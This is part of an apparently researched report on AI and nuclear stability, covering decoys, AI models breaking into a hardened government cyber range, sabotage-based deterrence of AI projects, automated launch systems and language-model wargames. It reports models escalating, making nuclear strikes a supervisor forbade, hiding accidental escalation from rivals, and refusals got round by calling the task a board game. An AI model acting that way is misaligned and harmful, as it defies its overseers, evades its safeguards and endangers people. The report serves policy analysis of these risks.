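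Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that hides. In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) explains Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems that would combine fake images, false radio signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy. Geist also thinks total awareness is impossible in principle. More sensors do not remove the need to reason from uncertain evidence, and an enemy can fake some of that evidence.

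Even simple decoys can reduce the share of launchers an attacker destroys. Suppose an attacker can destroy 99% of the objects it aims at but has weapons for only 100 of them. If the defender adds 100 convincing decoys to its 100 real launchers, each launcher has only a 50% chance of being targeted. The effective *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.495, and about 50 launchers survive. The decoys must fool every sensor, including infrared cameras that detect engine heat, as well as software that has monitored the same garage for months.

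Lieber and Press are right that nuclear forces have become harder to hide, but they do not show that an attacker could find all of them, as a disarming strike requires. Geist's reply is strongest for large countries with varied forces and good deception, and weaker for a state such as North Korea, which has a small territory and far richer enemies. Deception is also risky because false signals that protect launchers in a crisis could confuse the rival's warning system.

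### Breaking into command networks

An attacker that can stop launchers from receiving orders does not need to find them. A cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) could be an extreme case of correlated failure, since one flaw in a shared communications system might prevent orders from reaching any launcher.

Civilian tests provide the best public evidence of how well AI can break into networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network without human help.

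The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that represents a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

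Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but it had no login and had to take control of the research division's Windows systems. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Zorz also lists conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's protections, and no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the first line of defence. The security company Irregular found clearer limits in tests on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from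 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

An attacker targeting isolated parts of NC3 would face problems that Zero Energy did not include. These computers have no internet connection, so the attacker would have to get code in through a supplier, a maintenance device or an insider. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into an isolated Iranian enrichment plant this way and damaged centrifuges around 2010. But code inside an isolated part of NC3 could not easily consult a large model running in a distant data centre, so the attacker would have to do most of the work beforehand, on a copy of equipment that is often specialised, old and secret. The models in the test could keep experimenting on the target itself, which ran widely documented software.

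The result matters more for NC3's suppliers than for NC3 itself. A company that writes software for missiles or maintains radio stations may have an office network much like Zero Energy. An AI agent that broke into it could steal code, search that code for flaws and perhaps insert a new one before delivery. The test is therefore a good reason to expect more attacks through suppliers, but weak evidence that an AI could take over a launch system. It provides no evidence about whether software could forge an order that two officers must authenticate by hand.

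An intrusion can be dangerous even if it disables nothing. Code that copies messages may look the same as code that is waiting to block them, so a government that found such code during a crisis might conclude that its rival was preparing a first strike. This ambiguity is a common argument for banning cyber operations against NC3. Cyberattacks are also a poor basis for an actual disarming strike, because the attacker could not test its code on the real network and would never know whether a routine update had removed the flaw it relied on.

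As hacking becomes easier, more actors could also be behind an attack. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading models by six to ten months in 2025 and that the gap then narrowed, though it cautioned that they might not match the most recent jumps. A catalytic nuclear war is a war between two nuclear-armed states that a third party deliberately provokes. Johnson (2021) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, and Panda (2026) asks in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* whether the third party could one day be an AI system acting on its own. That remains speculation, but a small state or armed group would not need a new kind of AI to hide its role by attacking through another country's servers.

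### Clashes at machine speed

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act before an opponent can respond, or at "machine speed", as former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work put it. That speed is also dangerous. Suppose two rivals send autonomous boats to patrol the same strait, each programmed to fire if another vessel appears about to attack. One boat turns sharply to avoid a collision, and a rival boat treats the turn as an attack and fires. Others join in. By the time an admiral understands what has happened, both countries have lost a dozen boats, and each has a recording in which the other appears to shoot first.

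Financial markets offer a partial precedent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's safety system paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but no similar institution could impose a pause on two navies.

Such a clash would still be a long way from nuclear war. The boats carry no crew, so leaders would have no deaths to avenge and could call the incident a malfunction. The more serious risk is that AI might let one side win a conventional war very quickly. Horowitz explains that leaders who feared losing before they could make a considered decision might adopt launch on warning or delegate authority in advance. Time pressure also pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgements, and a state that is losing is more willing to strike first.

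Horowitz also gives reasons not to worry too much. Nuclear-armed states have always planned for conventional defeat, often on short timescales, and a rapid defeat would leave their nuclear weapons intact. Leaders also dislike arrangements that take decisions about escalation away from them. His argument is persuasive if conventional attacks leave nuclear forces alone, but they may not.

### Weapons and networks with two roles

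Many military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear missiles and the short-range conventional missiles an enemy might fire at a base or a ship. An attacker could have good reason to destroy either system in a conventional war, but the victim would also lose part of its nuclear capability. India's strikes in May 2025 on Pakistani bases with probable nuclear roles carried this risk, which does not depend on AI.

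AI could make the problem worse by making conventional attacks more thorough. Image-recognition software may learn to identify a DF-26 launcher reliably, but a photograph of a closed launcher does not show whether the warhead inside is nuclear or conventional. Software that ranks communications sites by traffic could put a relay shared by nuclear and conventional forces near the top of a target list because it is well connected, which is also why nuclear planners chose it.

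In the survivability example, if conventional strikes destroy 30 of the 100 launchers and *p* is 0.99 for the rest, the chance that at least one survives a later nuclear attack falls from 63% to about half. The victim would see its deterrent shrinking day by day and could not know whether the attacker intended to stop.

Attackers could reduce the risk by programming their software to exclude suspected nuclear sites, if they had good intelligence and were willing to spare useful targets. Defenders could separate their nuclear and conventional forces, but they have reasons not to. Entanglement may discourage an enemy from attacking the conventional forces. Separation could also make deliberate attacks on nuclear forces easier, even as it prevents accidental ones, because an enemy's software could more easily single out launchers used only for nuclear weapons.

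### Fear of a decisive lead

Some strategists worry more about an AI that could invent better sensors and cyberattacks than about any particular sensor or cyberattack. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at almost all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The first state to build either might find a way to disarm its rivals before they could react.

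*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why this fear could be destabilising. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds:

minimum prize = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the whole enemy arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the attacker's loss from attacking, regardless of the outcome. If *I* is 1, *D* is 100, and π comes from the independent cases in the table, then at *p* = 0.9 the prize would have to be worth about 3.8 million to justify a strike, or 38,000 times the damage from retaliation. The required value falls to 176 at *p* = 0.99 and about 12 at *p* = 0.999. Waiting is therefore the sensible choice when the enemy has a secure second strike.

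Under the model's assumptions, the winner of a race to AGI would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate, so neither side could make itself safe by waiting.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter states from building superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that a rival's superintelligence project would threaten a state's survival whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it, so the state would disable the project before it succeeded. If every power expected this, none would gain by trying to build superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

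The sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, secretly corrupting a model and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. It cites the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent, and adds that each side must be able to see what the other is doing and stop it. That is harder than nuclear deterrence, where a government can often wait for visible evidence of an attack before it retaliates. Under MAIM, a government would have to decide which training run was dangerous, probably from incomplete intelligence, and act before the run finished. If it guessed wrong, it would have attacked another nuclear power over an ordinary AI project.

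*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to mutual deterrence, since it could slow both sides down and so prevent a race. But the paper warns that deterrence could fail if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, because the only remaining threat would be a missile attack. A state would then have to choose between accepting its rival's lead and bombing a nuclear-armed country.

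Much depends on whether a lead in AI could neutralize a nuclear arsenal. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's argument about deception with the fears of Hendrycks and colleagues. If Geist is right, even a much better AI would face false evidence, moving targets and an ocean that is hard to search. It might design a sensor that solved these problems, but someone would still have to build and deploy thousands of them. That delay would give the weaker state time to adapt its forces, but it would also give a frightened government time to consider attacking while its weapons still worked.

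The Zero Energy result makes the first steps of MAIM look more practical, because an AI company's network resembles that simulated company more than NC3 does. But companies can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses. If defenders benefit more than attackers, covert sabotage will become harder, and MAIM will depend more on the threat of missiles.

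## Would a state gain by automating its nuclear threats?

A government that launched missiles at a nuclear-armed country would probably be destroyed when that country fired back, so its opponent has reason not to believe a threat to launch. Automation might solve this long-standing credibility problem by taking the launch decision away from anyone who could back out.

The problem is smallest in self-defence, because a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating. It is much larger when a state wants to use nuclear threats to gain something, such as a neighbour's territory. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites statistical work and case studies by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled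 Kashmir, hoping its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must choose between losing and crashing. Economists call this a commitment device. It makes a threat believable by removing the option of backing down.

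Thomas Schelling thought nuclear powers usually had to settle for a weaker kind of threat, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader cannot credibly threaten to start a suicidal war but can make one more likely, for instance by putting missiles on high alert or letting lower-ranking commanders fire them. The leader can raise this risk in small steps and lower it if the opponent gives way. A person must still choose to launch, unless something malfunctions.

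An automated system would remove that last choice. Unless its programmers had programmed it to account for the consequences, it would fire when its conditions were met, even if doing so was suicidal. People would still have to build it and switch it on, and they might include an override.

A commitment this strong is ruinous if the opponent does not give way. Suppose that seizing some territory is worth 10 to a state and that nuclear war would cost it 1,000. If its leader is bluffing, a failed threat costs nothing, because the leader simply does not fire. If a machine is certain to fire, the average result is:

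*a* × 10 − (1 − *a*) × 1,000

where *a* is the chance that the opponent backs down.

| Threat | Chance that the opponent backs down | Average result for the threatening state |
|---|---|---|
| Human bluff | 50% | +5 |
| Real automation | 59% | −404 |
| Real automation | 99.5% | +5 |
| Pretended automation | 59% | +5.9 |

With these invented figures, real automation does no better than an ordinary bluff until the opponent is almost certain to give in. Accidental launches would make real automation even worse. Pretending to automate works better, so the opponent has good reason to suspect pretence. The calculation changes for a leader who expects to lose power, and perhaps their life, if the invasion fails, because nuclear war may not seem much worse to them than defeat.

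### What Perimeter left to people

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was a system of the 1980s meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack had killed the leadership. It worked in several steps:

1. After a warning of attack, Soviet leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible and authorised the military to retaliate under set conditions.
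2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as radiation and seismic shocks.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker outside Moscow.
5. The officers could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that the officers' checklist required them to confirm that someone had switched the system on, that they had lost contact with the leadership, and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes. Perimeter thus automated much of the detection and communication but left people to activate it and to order the launch.

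Soviet engineers designed a version without the officers. In an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that his team planned for sensors to launch the command rockets directly. Two of his superiors approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then probably chief of the General Staff, rejected it. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that other witnesses in the same interview project said the automatic trigger was deployed for use only in crises. Surikov's account seems more likely, since a designer has little reason to deny that his own system entered service. General Andrian Danilevich also said that the military had stopped developing automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable.

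Perimeter was a poor commitment device because Moscow kept it secret. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it, thought the secrecy was "utter stupidity" because a retaliatory system deters only an enemy who knows about it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, was still surprised to hear of the system in 2009, saying, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

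Perimeter may have done more to calm Soviet leaders than to frighten American ones. Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, said an order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a research site that published his notes, argues this took pressure off leaders, who could issue the preliminary command without making an irreversible decision. On this account, the 1983 false alarm could not by itself have caused a launch. Russian commanders have since said that Perimeter still exists and has been improved, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, but it is not publicly known how much of it now runs without people.

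The United States relied more on delegation. Blair (1993) writes that American commanders traditionally had authority to order retaliation in similar conditions, when they had lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In Air University's 2019 essay *America Needs a Dead Hand*, the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. They were concerned about "attack-time compression". A submarine-launched missile arrives in about 15 minutes, half the time a land-based intercontinental missile takes, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy command centres before anyone detected them.

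The essay also considered three other responses: building forces that could better survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, and placing American missiles close enough to rivals to push them into negotiations. Lowther and McGiffin said they cared less about which option the government chose than about the shrinking time for decisions.

Lowther and McGiffin (2024) gave a fuller design in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. Soon after an election, the new president would study possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar one. In automatic mode, it would select and authorise that response itself. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would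 step in if they disagreed. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

This American design is riskier than Perimeter in one important respect, because it could respond to weapons still in flight, or to a false warning of them, whereas Perimeter would respond only after nuclear explosions. The American system would also select among responses, so if a rogue commander fired a few missiles, the software might apply the response the president had chosen for a deliberate attack of the same size.

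In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) objected that machine learning would give enemies new ways to attack the command system and that errors could build up as one subsystem passed information to the next. If 20 subsystems were each right 99% of the time, and their errors were independent, all 20 would be right only about 82% of the time. Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch some mistakes, but not those the algorithms shared.

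In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) replied that critics had turned the argument into a straw man. He said that people also make mistakes under stress, and that layers of protection, not perfect individuals, have prevented nuclear disasters so far. This is a fair defence of AI as one of those layers, but a weaker one of automatic mode, which would remove the people who could stop a mistaken launch.

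In practice, Lowther and McGiffin's design is a serious proposal to let a computer decide on a launch, because in automatic mode the software would decide whether an attack was happening, and the launch would follow from that. They also maintain that the design does not give AI the authority to decide, because the president chooses the responses in advance. On that reading, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* could still find no serious proposal of this kind.

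### The Estonia experiment

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people would find an automated threat more convincing. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to help defend it. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

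In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system was switched on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

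| Sample | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Did it increase fear of an accidental launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | Yes, by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear effect | Yes |
| 117 members of parliament (MPs), October 2024 | No, about 39% either way | Yes, by about 9 points | No clear effect |

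In the first survey, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed or how much people wanted to spend on defence.

The second survey left out the statements that Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might have an override. This made the two versions more alike. Automation still made nuclear use seem more likely. Its effect on support for crossing the line was in the same direction as before but no longer statistically significant.

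Each MP read both versions in random order. The nine-point drop in support was a net change of only ten or eleven people, and average support fell by 0.18 of a point on the seven-point scale. Making the threat explicit affected MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. They put the chance at about 34% after a vague warning from Putin and about 39% after an explicit threat, whether or not a computer was in control.

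Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why automation made MPs more cautious without making them think a launch was more likely. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine. They may also have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters if Russia had done something unprecedented. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. In theory, automation makes the threat more believable, and the opponent therefore backs down. Only the first survey, which had the starkest wording, clearly showed both effects.

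### From a survey to a crisis

The experiment told participants that the automated system was real and switched on, which removed the doubt that would matter most in practice. A prime minister would have to rely on incomplete intelligence to judge whether this was true. The prime minister could also consult nuclear advisers and allies, and talk to Moscow, before deciding. Most MPs are not nuclear experts and would not make the decision.

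Public opinion could still influence the people who would decide how to respond to a nuclear threat. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons. This suggests that a frightened public could push a government towards backing down. However, this evidence also comes from a survey, and participants were asked about using nuclear weapons, not about resisting a threat.

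Schwartz and Horowitz also did not ask anyone to play the Russian side. They acknowledge that leaders may hate to give up control, and Akhromeyev's rejection of the automatic trigger is a real example. In the example above, real automation requires near-certain success, and a nine-point drop in support falls far short of that. The results show that an automated threat can frighten people more than the same threat under human control, but not that a state would gain by making one.

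### Proving that a machine is in control

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could make its claim more believable by demonstrating the system, announcing it publicly or describing it privately. But a demonstration launch would not prove that nobody had pressed a button, and handing over the software would help the enemy find ways to disable it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out that inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is running, and that a determined state could disguise the code's purpose. A hidden override would be especially hard to rule out. A state that wanted to prove it had *not* automated its weapons would face the same difficulty.

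A state's claim to have automated its nuclear threats could have a large effect even if its adversary only partly believed it. Suppose NATO thinks there is a 2% chance that Putin would launch by choice, and a 10% chance that an automated system is real and certain to fire. NATO would then put the overall risk of a launch at 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 12%, which is six times the original 2%. It might back down without knowing whether the system existed.

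It might also respond in ways that made the crisis worse. It could try to disable the system with a cyberattack, which Russia might mistake for the start of a first strike. It could send ground troops, which the announced trigger did not cover, and hope that the software had no other triggers. Or it could announce an automated system of its own, leaving neither side able to back down.

### What a rule would have to cover

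Governments give up little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons if none of them wants automated launch. The evidence suggests that most don't, but that a government might if it wants to coerce an opponent during a crisis or fears that an attack could kill its leaders before they order retaliation.

A government that wants to coerce others with an automated nuclear system has to announce it, so other states would know about the claim immediately. They could agree in advance to condemn any such threat, whether or not the system exists. A rule that banned only building the system would not cover a state that falsely claims to have one, and bluffing is safer for that state than building one.

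A government that fears losing its leaders might keep its system secret, as Moscow did with Perimeter, which makes a ban harder to check. Such a government would be more likely to accept a rule that let it protect its ability to retaliate by other means, such as sturdier communications or officers with authority to act. Perimeter, as Hoffman described it, would satisfy a rule requiring a person to order the launch. But the officers in the bunker would have had little information beyond the sensor readings and the loss of contact with Moscow, so the rule would also have to specify what they must be able to check for themselves.

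## What do simulated crises show about advice from language models?

Even if a person must give the order to launch nuclear weapons, some of the advice they receive could come from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models can summarise intelligence, predict a rival's next move and draft options. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said supporters want AI to give a president a list of possible responses when there is almost no time to think. Nobody can test this advice in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers test the models in simulated crises.

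### How the simulations work

To simulate a crisis, a researcher writes a scenario with two or more countries, a dispute and a military balance, and prompts a language model to lead or advise one of the countries. The model usually picks from a list of actions that runs from talks to nuclear attack, and the researcher scores each action by severity. In longer games, a program or another model works out the consequences and starts the next turn. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each version of a scenario needs many runs.

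Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models of the GPT-4 generation in charge of invented nations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), summarising the study in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that all five models escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. They add that a 2025 study of 12 later models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

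*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, the models differed from the experts and from each other. Results also changed when the researchers asked the models to simulate a discussion among the players instead of asking directly for the team's decision.

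### Twenty-one games

The most detailed nuclear experiment is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its rival and its own judgement.
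2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It announced one action and then chose one, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both choices at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further.

The menu had 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on cities. A limited nuclear strike scored 450, and a threat to destroy major cities scored 850. Payne showed the models descriptions of the actions but not the scores. To simulate accidents, he gave any action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of becoming an action one to three steps worse, and only the side responsible would know that this was unintended.

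| Model | Games at 450 or higher | Games at 850 or higher | Games at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, and the figure made headlines, but it probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. The actions at 850 and 950 are threats, so a model could pass 450 without using a weapon. King's College London describes the 95% as games in which models threatened nuclear strikes.

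All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice, which was a final warning in one game and several battlefield strikes in the other.

No model chose any of the eight concessions available. Nuclear escalation also seldom made a rival retreat. The other side de-escalated in four of the 28 cases where a model acted at 450 or higher and the game continued. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to explain them, but no model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended.

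### Deadlines and misread rivals

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17% of its games and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six games out of eight.

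Payne suspects that training on human feedback, which rewards answers people approve of, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but not a firm prohibition. He can't confirm this without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. He also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario it came with. In one deadline scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat would destroy their government.

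The models also assessed each other in writing, often perceptively. In their reasoning, Claude described GPT-5.2's side as "systematic bluffers", and GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them". Claude's forecasts of a rival's next action were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

The forecasts failed when they mattered most. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through and predicted a purely conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear one. For anyone who wants advice from a model, this is more worrying than the number of simulated strikes, because staff could find a model's forecasts accurate for months in peacetime and then rely on them just when the rival stops behaving as usual.

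### How much depends on the game

The rules of Payne's simulation favoured escalation. The more aggressive side gained territory, and victory depended on territory, not on how many people survived. A model that made concessions was playing badly, so the models may have made none simply because they were playing to win.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a small test that supports this objection. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra battlefield nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not know whether the goal or the lack of a menu explains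 the difference from Payne's results.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, instead blame the models' training. They argue that the texts models learn from contain a great deal about coercion and deterrence and relatively little about de-escalation. Both explanations could be right, since an instruction to win may lead a model to draw on those texts.

In the games described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. The author had reached similar conclusions from exercises with people.

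A prompt's wording can matter as much as the rules. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose enemy could not retaliate, so that launching guaranteed victory. In the version where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37%. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

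Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. This supports the objection that models treat such tests as fiction and might be more careful in a real crisis. But officers also run wargames, and refusals offer weak protection if a user can avoid them by calling the problem a game.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game, so the models had no opponent and nothing to win. Experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the company Scale AI put 151 scenarios to eight models. They varied the country and the wording, shuffled the options, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than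 2% of its answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its record shows how little a single number means:

| Test | Nuclear choices by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher in 100% of games |
| Touchent, where launching wins without risk | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
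| Jensen and colleagues, single questions | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from counting games in some rows and single answers in others. If a player had an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, it would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games (1 − 0.98^20 = 33%). The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the goals and rules.

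Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ, and some answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

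### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all three models in Payne's tournament. OpenAI, for example, has moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into the Zero Energy network. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Touchent tested models of that generation, so their percentages apply to older systems.

Language models have remained sensitive to framing even as their scores have changed. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute between allies over Greenland. Prompts that emphasised coercion made all eight more likely to escalate, while prompts that emphasised norms made escalation less likely. The game measured steps such as economic pressure and leaving the alliance, not nuclear strikes.

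In an informal test from November 2026, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked even newer models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when those civilians were American, but did so in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese or Iranian. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. One blogger's test is weak evidence about nuclear advice, but it suggests that a ministry can't assume newer models are free of the problem, or that two models from the same company will behave alike.

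### Advice without authority

There is no public evidence that any government lets a language model decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Payne writes that nobody proposes it, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) opposes it outright. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about a machine starting a war by itself.

A model could still influence the person who decides. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could worsen leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

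Ellsberg's model shows how advice could change a decision. Suppose a leader would strike first if the chance of an enemy attack exceeded 60%, and currently puts it at 50%. A language model's summary then describes an attack as imminent. The leader believes that the language model writes such summaries twice as often before real attacks as before false scares, so the estimate rises to 67%, past the threshold. If the language model actually writes them equally often in both cases, the estimate should have stayed at 50%. A rule requiring human authorisation would not have prevented this error.

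Officials could also exploit a model's inconsistent answers. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs, staff who ask it five times have a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. An official who already favoured a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then present the result as independent analysis. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of wargames run with language models. Automation bias would make such advice harder to challenge.

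Human advisers also disagree, change their minds and recommend terrible things. The case against using a model in crisis planning would be much weaker if leaders made better decisions with it than without it, but none of these experiments tested whether they do.

### What a defence ministry would need to know

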